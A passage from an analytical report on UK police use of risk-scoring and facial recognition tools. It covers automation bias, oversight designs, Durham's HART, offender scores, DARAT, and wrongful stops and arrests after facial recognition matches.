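Trust also changes with experience. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a good record can make users less alert when a rare mistake occurs. In experiments published in 2015, however, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Rejecting good advice can have grave consequences. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and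 colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies and proposals from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches depend on people reliably catching an algorithm's mistakes, which most research shows they cannot do. Training and explicit instructions to check the output do not eliminate automation bias. Explanations can even increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

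He also thinks the task itself is unreasonable. A government usually adopts an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to predict better than its staff. It then asks the same staff to judge the quality of each prediction, which is harder than making their own prediction.

Green's second argument is that oversight policies can do harm. If officials believe a human will correct the errors, they may approve a tool they would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, they can blame the person who used it. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have done better, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because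 they chose to use the system.

A good reply to the first argument is that people can be useful overseers without being perfect. Green himself mentions a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and the better bail judges did something similar. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than those who did not, though still less well than the algorithm alone. The alternatives to combining officer and tool are an automatic decision or the unaided judgement that did poorly in Grove and colleagues' comparison. The officer also has a role beyond catching errors, because the law requires a constable who makes an arrest to hold the suspicion personally.

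This reply does not answer the second argument. Officers' freedom to ignore an untested tool does not make it acceptable, because the force does not know whether they will ignore it at the right times. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it improves the decisions of the people who will use it, including through experiments with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the tool is not trustworthy. That seems right for a domestic abuse grade, where a wrong score could mislead an officer about a risk to somebody's life. His demand for public approval of each tool is more debatable, because it could delay a useful one for months.

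### Designs for resolving disagreement

In 2018 RUSI's *Machine Learning Algorithms and Police Decision-Making* pointed to a lack of research on how algorithms influence officers' decisions and called for officers to keep their discretion. It also recommended that the College of Policing establish a "clear process for resolving disagreements" between professional judgement and an algorithm, according to the University of Winchester's *Police Use of Machine Learning Algorithms Needs New Regulatory Framework*. The College's 2025 guidance leaves such disagreements to the officer's judgement without setting out a process. *AI*, a comment article in Police Professional, still treats as unsolved the question of what should happen when a person disagrees with an AI recommendation and harm follows.

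A force could choose among at least four designs:

| Design | Errors it should reduce | Errors it may create |
|---|---|---|
| The officer decides alone | Errors from old or missing data, which the officer can correct at once | Careless or prejudiced departures that nobody notices |
| A supervisor reviews each departure | Departures without a good reason | Acceptance of wrong outputs to avoid the review, and delay |
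| A second person judges without seeing the score | Automation bias, and dangers that one person overlooked | More false alarms, and judgements from the file alone |
| Officers may depart only towards more caution | Warnings that officers wrongly dismiss | False positives that nobody can correct |

Leaving the decision to the officer suits urgent cases and fits the legal rule that officers must exercise their discretion personally. It also gives the most influence to the person who has met the people involved, but the results then depend heavily on who that officer is. Custody officers in Durham often disagreed with their force's tool, and under this approach nobody would routinely find out whether such officers were right.

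Allegheny County already requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, though Green lists this among the measures that still need evaluation. A supervisor can ask whether the fact an officer relied on to override the tool was new, relevant and true. But she has seen the same score and usually knows less about the incident than the officer does, so she may well side with the tool. If supervisors also reviewed some decisions that followed the tool, officers would have less reason to avoid overriding it. Officers would need to be able to act before review when there is immediate danger.

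In a blind second judgement, a colleague reads the file and grades the case without seeing the score or the officer's grade. Suppose the officer and the colleague each overlook a real danger in 20 per cent of cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it in 4 per cent, but the true figure would be higher because they would be reading many of the same records. False alarms would also increase. If each person wrongly raised the grade in 10 per cent of harmless cases, and either could raise it alone, the rate could reach 19 per cent. The colleague would not have met Dana either, and might miss something obvious to anybody in the flat.

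This design also takes a lot of resources, so a force would probably have to keep it for serious decisions that can wait a few hours. In a less demanding version, the officer records her own view before she sees the output. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. It would not have worked for PC Malik, because the control room told her about the flag while she was on her way.

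The one-way rule would let officers raise the tool's risk grade but never lower it. This has obvious appeal in domestic abuse, where a missed case can end in a death. The earlier example of 1,000 invented cases illustrates the drawback. Suppose officers raise the grade in 90 unflagged cases, five of which end in serious harm. If the rule allowed it, they would also lower the grade in 44 flagged cases, four of which end in serious harm.

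| Rule | Harmful cases not graded high | Harmless cases graded high |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 10 | 95 |
| Officers may only raise the grade | 5 | 180 |
| Officers may raise or lower it | 9 | 140 |

These officers have real skill, since 44 flagged cases chosen at random for lowering would have included about 13 harmful ones, rather than four. But letting officers lower grades means missing those four cases in return for 40 fewer false alarms. The one-way rule looks sensible if a high grade leads only to an extra phone call, but the false alarms matter much more if it leads officers to urge women to leave their homes or takes specialists away from other victims.

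The rule could also make the tool worse. The tool in Dana's case uses earlier risk grades, so if officers could only raise them, it would later flag cases more often even if the danger had not changed. Green cites evidence from several places that American judges already tend to depart in the harsher direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants and so increasing the number in detention.

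"More caution" also means different things in different decisions. For an officer with a facial recognition alert, the cautious choice may be to leave the person alone. For a custody sergeant considering a rehabilitation scheme, it may seem cautious to refuse a man a place, but refusal could make him more likely to offend later. A force that adopted a one-way rule would have to specify, for each decision, whom the caution is meant to protect. It would also need an exception for facts as decisive as Lee's emigration, because a rule that made officers ignore them could unlawfully fetter their discretion.

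## What happened when UK forces gave officers risk scores?

All four designs assume that a score will sometimes change what an officer does. British forces have given risk scores to custody officers and offender managers since about 2016, and two forces have been developing a tool for domestic abuse. Researchers know a fair amount about how accurate some of these scores were and what officers thought of them, but much less about whether the scores changed decisions or improved them.

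### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was one of the first machine-learning tools a British force used in its operations. It helped custody officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a scheme that offers some suspects an alternative to prosecution. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of tools in British criminal justice, describes Checkpoint as a four-month programme tailored to the person's needs. The police do not charge anyone who completes it.

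HART forecast a suspect's offending over the next two years. According to Oswald, in *Considering the 'FAT' implications of the use of machine learning*, "high" risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. "Medium" or "moderate" meant a less serious new offence, and "low" meant no new offence. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint.

The tool was a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree uses the answers to a series of questions, such as how long ago the person last offended, to produce a forecast. The computer builds each tree from a different random selection of past cases, so their forecasts often differ. In a standard random forest, each tree's forecast counts as one vote, and the forecast with the most votes becomes the result. If 45 trees out of 100 vote for moderate, 35 for high and 20 for low, the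 result is moderate, even though most trees voted for something else. An officer who saw only "moderate" would not know how close the vote had been.

Oswald and colleagues report that the developers built HART from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 predictors, most of them about the person's criminal history, and had no data from other forces or from the Police National Computer. In their April 2017 *Written evidence* to Parliament, Oswald and Urwin add that HART used the number of intelligence reports about a person but not their content. It would therefore have treated five malicious tips the same as five reliable ones. A custody officer could read the reports and tell the difference, which is one reason Durham left the decision to its officers.

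The developers deliberately made HART overestimate risk. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice, explained that the worst error would be a "low" forecast for someone who turned out to be high risk. Developers can make a forest more cautious by, for example, building the trees from a larger share of cases that ended in serious offences. More trees then predict "high", which also produces more false positives. In Durham, a wrong "high" could keep someone off Checkpoint and lead to a prosecution they might have avoided.

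Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it. Its forecasts were right in 62.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 68.5 per cent the developers had estimated while building it. Oswald and colleagues call this validation independent, which is true of the data, but Urwin worked for the force and her thesis supervisor, the Cambridge criminologist Geoffrey Barnes, had helped to develop HART.

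HART was least accurate for the people it was most important to identify, rating only 52.7 per cent of those who went on to commit a serious offence as high risk. Its developers nevertheless claimed 98 per cent success in avoiding the worst error, which was to rate a dangerous person as low risk. Both figures can be true if HART rated most of the people it missed as moderate risk. Those people would then have been eligible for Checkpoint, so the 98 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

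The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported the 98 per cent as the accuracy of "low" forecasts, which is a different claim. If police arrest a man for shoplifting after a "low" forecast, the forecast was wrong but was not the dangerous error the developers meant.

### Custody officers against the model

Durham asked custody officers to make their own forecast whenever they used HART. In the early results, officers avoided both extremes and chose "moderate" 61.4 per cent of the time. They agreed with the model in 55.5 per cent of cases.

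The agreement rate does not show whether the forecasts were right, because an officer and a model can agree and both be wrong. Some agreement is also inevitable when both choose the middle category so often. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* gives figures the campaign group obtained for HART's whole period of use. About 54 per cent of the forecasts were moderate, 31 per cent low and 15 per cent high, although the three categories add up to 400 more than the stated total of 22,265. If officers had assigned their own forecasts at random, with 61.4 per cent moderate, they would still have agreed with HART in roughly 39 to 45 per cent of cases, only somewhat less than they actually did.

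Researchers checked HART's and the officers' forecasts against who came back into custody within two years. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports Barnes's preliminary results for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent. HART's advantage came entirely from cases where the two disagreed. If officers had always adopted HART's forecast, they would have made between one and two more correct forecasts per 100 people.

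Thompson also reports larger leads for HART in the high and low categories, but it is unclear from the wording what the percentages measure. Barnes valued the tool's consistency as well as its accuracy, because it applied the same rules to everybody and drew on more cases than an officer would see in decades. He thought the results also showed that human judgement was "clearly worth listening to".

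HART's accuracy of 53.8 per cent is better than chance, because a random guess among three categories would be right only a third of the time. Fair Trials is therefore wrong to call it no better than flipping a coin. A harder test would be to compare HART with rating everybody moderate risk. That would have been more accurate than HART if more than 53.8 per cent of the group had gone on to commit a less serious offence.

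Police decisions also affect the outcomes used to check the forecasts. Oswald and Urwin give the example of an officer who forecasts high risk when the model forecasts low. If the police always act on the higher forecast and the person goes to prison, nobody can find out whether they would have reoffended. Checkpoint causes a similar problem, because each person it stops from reoffending makes a "moderate" forecast look wrong.

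### Postcodes and the end of HART

Critics objected most to how HART used a person's address. Its inputs included the home postcode and, at first, Mosaic, a set of commercial neighbourhood profiles that Durham bought from the data company Experian. According to Fair Trials, one profile was called "Asian Heritage", and another, "Crowded Kaleidoscope", described "multi-cultural" families in cramped flats. A suspect's forecast could therefore depend partly on assumptions about their neighbours taken from a marketing database.

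Using postcodes in the model could also reinforce past policing. Durham's own 2017 study of HART noted that if officers focused on high-risk postcodes, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would become data for the next version of the model. That version would rate the same postcodes as even riskier.

Durham changed HART after concerns that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas, according to the press report *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. Oswald lists Mosaic as a predictor "in the process of being removed", but still includes the postcode. Removing Mosaic dealt with the offensive profiles but did not end the possible feedback loop.

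According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended. Fair Trials says it stopped in 2021. The force said that refining and updating the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. It did not claim that officers had found the tool useless or that a court had stopped its use.

### Offender scores in daily policing

HART assessed people who were already in custody. Other forces have scored everyone with a certain kind of police record, so that officers can decide whom to visit, investigate or arrest first. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, studied one such system, which an unnamed mid-sized English force had used continuously since 2016.

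The score multiplies two numbers. The first comes from a decision tree that estimates the risk of reoffending from the number, timing and type of a person's recent offences. The second is the total harm of all the offences in their criminal career, measured in points, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. Suppose one man has a murder on his record and a reoffending value of 0.4, and another has two burglaries and a value of 0.5. Both get a score of 40, though an officer would want to handle them very differently. The force's system helps officers distinguish such cases by also showing the two numbers separately and linking to the case files.

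In 2018 Marciniak interviewed seven members of the force, including a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two offender managers. They filtered the list by area or type of offence rather than simply working down it, and when they did not recognise a name, they opened the files to see what had raised the score. The chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on the force's "most wanted" list because police had arrested her and more than 20 others in a murder inquiry. She had not been charged, so officers took her off the list. The developers had designed the score to count only convictions and cases awaiting a court decision, so her arrest should not have raised it. Officers found this error by reading her file and would have missed it if they had seen only the score.

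The score also alerted officers to dangers they had missed. In one case a neighbour reported a domestic incident, and the officers who attended treated it as an argument between two brothers. A high score prompted a colleague to look again. The chief inspector thought, given the younger brother's history, that he might pick up a knife and stab his brother, and the police put stronger safeguards in place. The score changed the decision, probably for the better, but nobody can know whether the stabbing would have happened.

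Officers also acted on dangers that the score had missed. A detective chief inspector recalled a woman who received threats by post and was later stabbed. The system gave little warning because the case escalated quickly and had no precedent in police records. The neighbourhood sergeant had to deal with people whose persistent low-level offending worried residents but did not produce high scores. Officers set these priorities themselves but felt they had to explain why the data did not reflect them.

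Scores could also lead the police to treat two people wanted for the same offence differently because of their pasts, although this may prevent a worse crime. The manager responsible for the system said a suspected shoplifter might become a priority for arrest because the person was "a really nasty individual", not because of the shoplifting. Marciniak warns that cuts to social services could make the treatment of high scorers harsher, since the police may be able to arrest them more easily than find them drug treatment or housing.

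### Defending a decision against the score

The chief inspector in Marciniak's study worried that the system would show a high risk, nobody would act and someone would come to harm. He expected people to ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Staff brought the scores to meetings about priorities, where they felt particularly obliged to justify ignoring a score. A high score could therefore influence an officer's decision even when the officer thought the score was wrong.

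Lina Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff University found a similar worry in Avon and Somerset Police in 2018. The force used a score from 0 to 100 that combined the likelihood of offending with the harm it might cause. Oswald cites an inspector from the study who was nervous about the "defenceability" of acting against the algorithm's recommendation. Such an officer may formally be free to depart from the score, but has a personal reason not to. The National Decision Model includes a promise of support for officers who decide reasonably, even if harm follows, but neither interviewee seems to have felt sure of that support if they went against a score.

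Two comments cannot show how common this fear is. The manager coordinating the software's adoption introduced Marciniak to his interviewees, who were "power users": people who had given the developers feedback or used the software heavily. Marciniak acknowledges that they were probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues. He also relied mainly on what they told him and did not watch them make decisions. Even if the seven interviewees had been chosen at random, there would be a 48 per cent chance that none of them had experienced a problem affecting one user in ten. Small interview studies can show that something happens, and sometimes why, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or whether it does any good.

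### A less enthusiastic group of users

West Midlands Police is a useful comparison because its offender managers had to try a new system. The system combined a harm score, which described a person's current offending on a scale from "low" to "super high", with a machine-learning model that forecast whether someone would move on to more harmful offending. Babuta (2022), in *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score*, evaluated a trial that ran in two units from October 2021 to May 2022. He interviewed 15 officers and staff and received 11 survey replies.

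None of the nine constables and sergeants who answered the survey found the score or the forecast useful, and none used the score regularly. Both inspectors who replied found them useful. One constable found 900 people with high scores in his or her area and did not intend to check them all. Others complained of waiting several minutes for a single record, or of high scores for people already in prison. A sergeant said young people who posed a significant risk were missing from the results.

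Some names were missing because the system covered only people whom West Midlands Police had charged, which left out uncharged suspects and offenders who had moved from another area. The force had excluded uncharged suspects on the advice of its ethics committee, which was concerned about giving them risk scores. But officers continued to assess and manage these suspects without the system, and Babuta questions whether the exclusion was more ethical if it also made officers distrust the scores.

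Babuta could not check whether the reported errors were real, so the complaints do not prove that the system was inaccurate. The inspectors' confidence is equally hard to verify. One thought the score was "very accurate" because he and his colleagues recognised the names it produced. This is the same mistake as treating agreement in Durham as accuracy, since a score that mostly matches what officers already believe will seem right to them even if those beliefs are wrong.

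Most users did not understand the difference between the harm score and the forecast. Someone could have a "low" harm score and a 90 per cent chance of moving on to more harmful offending, which would baffle an officer who thought both described the person's record. Everyone in the trial had received training, but one sergeant described it as an hour over Skype that left them "as confused as when I started". The College of Policing now expects officers to have a far better understanding than this.

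The contrast with Marciniak's study is probably partly due to who took part, but the design of the systems may matter too. Marciniak's interviewees could open a person's case files on the same platform as the score. In the West Midlands, officers had to search another system to find out why someone had scored highly, which took time they did not have. Asking officers to question a score is unrealistic if each check takes ten minutes and there are hundreds of names.

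Inspectors in the West Midlands said the score had changed decisions. They had used it to remove many people from supervision and to identify a group of under-25s, most of whom no one had been actively managing. Babuta did not measure whether either change reduced harm. He concluded that there was not enough evidence to extend the system and recommended further evaluation first.

### Domestic abuse: from DASH to DARAT

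Officers had a structured method for assessing domestic abuse risk long before they were offered machine learning. Under DASH, a questionnaire used by most UK forces, an officer asks the victim about factors associated with serious harm and then grades the risk. Turner, Medina and Brown tested DASH in what they describe as the largest European study of its kind. The officers' predictions were "little better than random", and each question at best weakly predicted whether the victim would suffer further abuse.

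The researchers also built a statistical model that used only the DASH answers, and it did only modestly better than the officers. In Paul Meehl's terms, the police had a problem with gathering information as well as with combining it. Replacing the officer with a formula would not have helped much, because the answers contained too little information about what would happen next.

Hampshire and Thames Valley therefore set out to use more data. Their Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) is a random forest like HART, but it assesses a domestic incident using the DASH record if there is one, details of the incident and the police histories of both people. The two forces describe it in a transparency record, an official form on which public bodies explain their algorithms. DARAT would grade a case as high if it predicted a listed serious offence in the next year, medium if it predicted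 other domestic offending, and standard if it predicted none.

The developers found that DASH grades were correct in only 46.83 per cent of cases by these definitions. An early version of DARAT was about 20 percentage points better, which would put it at around 67 per cent, and nearly three times as sensitive to the worst outcomes. These results need some caution. Under DASH, an officer may reasonably grade a case as standard because she does not expect serious harm. If the man later commits a minor domestic offence, her grade counts as wrong under DARAT's definitions. DARAT could also still miss most of the most harmful cases, depending on how many DASH identified. If DASH had identified ten in every 100, DARAT would miss more than 70.

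The model may also have learned to treat some dangerous cases as safe if police had successfully protected the victims in similar earlier cases. The developers thought it "sadly likely" that earlier police action had made no major difference, but they planned to examine this further.

DARAT would advise the supervisor who sets the final risk grade. The forces expected to require stronger evidence to lower the tool's grade than to raise it. This is a milder form of the rule that officers may depart from a tool's output only to be more cautious.

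Hampshire and Thames Valley Police recognised that officers might override the tool regardless of the evidence, or might rely on it and stop using their discretion. They proposed "good training" on what the model can and cannot do to address both problems. They had not yet designed this training, and research on automation bias gives little reason to think that training alone would be enough.

The transparency record has no date. A copy from May 2026 still described DARAT as in development and not in use for decisions, but that description may be several years out of date, since the data used to build the model ended in March 2021. When the record was written, the forces still had to check the tool for bias and test its display with front-line officers. The accuracy figures therefore come from old data and do not show what a supervisor would do with a DARAT grade.

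### Did the scores improve decisions?

| Tool | Did the score change decisions? | Were the changed decisions better? |
|---|---|---|
| HART | Unclear. Durham had not released the numbers diverted or charged after a forecast when Fair Trials published its figures | Unknown. Always following HART would have made forecasts slightly more accurate |
| The score in Marciniak's study | Yes, in several cases that officers described | Plausibly in some cases, but with no comparison group |
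| Avon and Somerset's score | Possibly, since an inspector worried about acting against it | Unknown from the inspector's comment |
| The West Midlands score | Yes, according to inspectors, though constables and sergeants rarely used it | Babuta did not measure this |
| DARAT | No, because the forces had not put it into use | Untested |

More accurate forecasts would not settle the question in the last column. Suppose HART correctly forecasts that a woman will commit another minor offence, and the custody officer sends her to Checkpoint instead of charging her. That decision is better only if Checkpoint does more good than prosecution would, for her or for the people she might harm. Similarly, a correct "high" grade for domestic abuse helps a victim only if the police then do something that protects her.

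A force could test this by showing officers the score in a random half of cases and comparing what happened to people in each half. Suppose the score changed the decision for one person in ten, and reoffending among those people fell from 50 to 40 per cent. That would be an impressive result, but reoffending in the whole half would fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. By a standard calculation, the force would need about 39,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and HART made only around 22,000 assessments in total.

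The trial could be smaller if officers first recorded their own forecasts and the force then randomised whether they saw the tool's score only in cases where the tool disagreed, since seeing the score is most likely to matter in those cases. Durham's officers were already recording their forecasts, and the BBC reported in 2017 that the force planned a randomised experiment in which officers would see the score in some cases. The preliminary results that Thompson describes compare the accuracy of the officers' and HART's forecasts, but do not cover what officers decided after seeing HART's.

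## How do officers decide after a facial recognition match?

Police have stopped and arrested the wrong people after facial recognition matches, even though a match should be easier to use well than a risk score. An officer can often check a match in minutes by finding out who the person is, whereas it can take two years to learn whether a forecast of reoffending was right.

British police use facial recognition in three main ways, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*. All forces can run retrospective searches, which compare an existing image, such as a CCTV still, with photographs the police hold. About 18 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. In South Wales and Gwent, officers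 can also photograph someone they have stopped and search for the face with a mobile app.

### A live alert, step by step

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, an APP from March 2022, is the national guidance on live use. Each force writes its own procedure to accompany it. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) adopted its current policy in September 2024, and two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), examined it in detail in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

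Before a deployment, the force draws up a watchlist of people whose faces the system will look for. Under the APP, a superintendent or more senior officer normally has to authorise the deployment in writing. There must also be reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will be at the location. The Met's watchlist can include suspects, people the courts want and people under certain court orders. The Met can also add vulnerable people and victims of serious crime if it has specific intelligence that they are likely to be in the area.

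The reason a person is on the watchlist matters to the officer who receives the alert. If a court has issued a warrant for a man's arrest, she mainly needs to establish that she has found him. If he is under a court order, she also has to find out whether he is breaching it. A missing person may have done nothing wrong.

The software converts each passing face into numbers, compares them with the watchlist and produces a similarity score. The Met has set its threshold at 0.64 since 25 July 2024, up from 0.6 for most of the previous four and a half years. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. If a face scores below the threshold, the system deletes its data immediately and keeps the face blurred on the operator's screen.

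The College of Policing requires trained staff to review each alert and decide whether to act on it. In the Met, specially trained "engagement officers" compare the two images. They must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have produced the alert.

Under the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a conversation with the person, but the "general expectation" is that officers will engage. An officer with doubts could reasonably conclude that she should stop the person anyway. The College notes that police normally have no power to make people remove clothing that covers their face just because they are passing a camera. It tells officers to use the National Decision Model when they consider asking them to, which is one of the few places where the College applies the model to an algorithm.

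Under the Met's policy, officers should not arrest, search or detain someone on the basis of an alert alone. They should first make enough enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds. The exception is when a person does not comply and the officer has an "honestly held belief" that she must act before checking. She must then check as soon as she reasonably can. Officers should read this exception cautiously, because the law on arrest also requires reasonable grounds.

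### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, under the Met's earlier policy, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, after the system wrongly matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breach of bail, following an allegation that he had seriously injured Mr Thompson.

The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the encounter after he showed them his passport photograph on his phone and they considered information about his brother on the Police National Computer. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement.

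The passport and the police record were useful because they did not depend on facial resemblance. Comparing the two faces again would probably not have helped much, since the brothers looked alike. The officers' doubts were also useful, and could have led them to check the brother's record before they asked for fingerprints.

Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes studied early trials in London and South Wales and saw alerts affecting how officers formed suspicion. They argued that officers' discretion also shapes what the technology achieves. The London research that Green cites, which found officers too ready to accept matches, comes from the same period. Live systems now produce far fewer false alerts, but officers may be no better at spotting those that remain.

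### How often live alerts are right

Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, the Met's system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of its alerts were false. Over the rest of the year it produced 453 alerts, none of them false. At the earlier rate, nine or ten would have been false, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The higher threshold probably helped, though it may also have led to more false negatives.

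From 1 January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of these cases the police did not engage with the person. Officers may have spotted the mistake, or the person may have disappeared into the crowd. Even if officers spotted all four mistakes, their checks prevented contact with the wrong person in only a third of cases. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are better evidence about today's officers than the early trials are.

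The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the Met's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 when it held 10,000. Officers therefore need to know the size of the watchlist to judge how far to trust an alert.

The Met told the court that the NPL had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and nobody challenged this. But when errors are this rare, a test needs very many faces to detect a difference. Essex Police paused its live system in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias. It later revised its procedures and said it was confident that operations could resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

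Arrests are rising quickly. The Met's last annual report counted 962 in the year to September 2025. By autumn 2026 the force was claiming more than 3,000 in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Met had not published a 2026 edition by early November. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The figures below come from individual forces, as reported in the press, including in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

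| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, six-month pilot in Croydon | over 470,000 | over 170 | about 2,800 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments in a year | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Thames Valley, December 2025 to early 2026 | about 100,000 | 6 | about 16,700 |
| Suffolk, three operations in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

The Croydon cameras produced only one false alert, which did not lead to an arrest. Croydon's higher arrest rate may reflect its watchlists or its location as much as the officers' skill. Arrest totals can also overstate the technology's contribution. Two of Suffolk's four arrests took place during a deployment that produced no alerts, so officers must have made them for other reasons.

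Correct alerts do not always lead to arrest. Hampshire's four operations in Southampton produced 20 confirmed alerts and nine arrests. The difference is not necessarily a failure, since some people on a watchlist may be obeying their court orders and others may need help.

### Retrospective searches

The College of Policing's APP on live facial recognition does not cover retrospective searches. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The National Police Chiefs' Council tells forces to treat a match as intelligence, not fact.

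An officer with a live alert may have a minute before the person is out of sight. After a retrospective search, an investigator usually has time to look for other evidence before police contact the person. She can check how old the photograph is, look for better footage and find out whether the person has any link to the place. She can also consider a voluntary interview, which would let him offer an alibi without being arrested.

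These checks matter more because the national search software performs much worse for some groups. It uses an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. Tests published in December 2025 found false positive rates at certain settings of 5.5 per cent for black faces, 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white faces. A false positive in such tests normally means that the software returns a match when the right person is not in the database. On that definition, 1,000 searches for Asian suspects who are not in the database would produce about 40 false matches, and 1,000 for white suspects would usually produce none or one.

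The Conversation cites NPL data showing that the police search system returns the correct identity in 99 per cent of cases. The system can only do this when the person is in the database, and an investigator does not usually know whether her suspect is. If the police have never photographed him, the best possible result is no match.

In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office published audits of five forces and reported that they complied with data protection law better when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches. It made 107 recommendations and raised concerns about the demographic differences in the national algorithm. The Home Office plans to give forces a replacement algorithm in 2027 and says it was highly accurate and free of bias in independent tests.

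The Met identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, 2,126 of them through facial recognition and the rest through people, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Mike Neville, a former Met detective who founded a unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, obtained the figures and thinks the money for facial recognition would be better spent on staff. The figures do not measure how often the software or the people were right.

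### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his family's home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, after a retrospective facial recognition search matched his custody photograph with CCTV footage. He says he had never been to Milton Keynes and offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at about 2 a.m.

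Thames Valley Police wrote to Mr Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It also said publicly that officers had made their own visual assessment that he matched the man in the footage, and it denied that the arrest was unlawful. These explanations could both be true. The software may have picked him out because of bias, and the officers may then have agreed with the match, in which case their check did not correct the bias.

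An officer who sees a resemblance between the suspect and the matched photograph has learned very little, because the software selected the photograph for that resemblance. Suppose only one custody photograph in a million were similar enough to convince her. A database of 19 million would contain 19 of them, and most would probably show innocent people. Her opinion is also not independent corroboration, because she and the software have compared the same two images.

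A visual comparison is more useful for ruling somebody out. Mr Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. A beard proves little, since a man can grow one, but a clear difference in age or bone structure should make an officer doubt the match. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they had known he was not the suspect after looking at the footage and his picture. If so, a careful comparison could have prevented the arrest. But his account is one side of a dispute, and the officers may have found the differences easier to see with him in the room.

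His solicitor, Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, lists other warning signs that he says the police ignored:

- **Distance.** Mr Choudhury lived 100 miles from the burglary. This is fairly weak evidence, because burglars can travel, but it should have prompted the police to look for some connection with Milton Keynes.
- **No convictions.** The police had his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, in 2021. His presence in the database was therefore no reason to suspect him of burglary.
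- **An old photograph.** The police had taken it more than four years before the burglary. If he already looked older in it than the man in the footage, the gap in age was a strong reason for doubt.

None of these would have cleared him, but each could have led an investigator to ask for more evidence. The work meetings were potentially much stronger evidence, since the police could have checked them with his employer.

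Mr Choudhury is claiming damages. *Automated facial recognition software*, published by his barristers' chambers, Doughty Street, says his claim includes false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. The case was still open in late October 2026. What the Hampshire officers knew may be important, since under O'Hara they needed grounds of their own.

An officer who dealt with Mr Choudhury's complaint saw no need to raise it for wider organisational learning, because senior staff were already reviewing facial recognition. This overlooks the purpose of the review stage of the National Decision Model, because investigators would not learn what to check before an arrest just by having the algorithm replaced. The problem extends beyond Thames Valley. In January 2026, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after a facial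 recognition match and held for 13 hours.

### Bridges and the 2026 challenge

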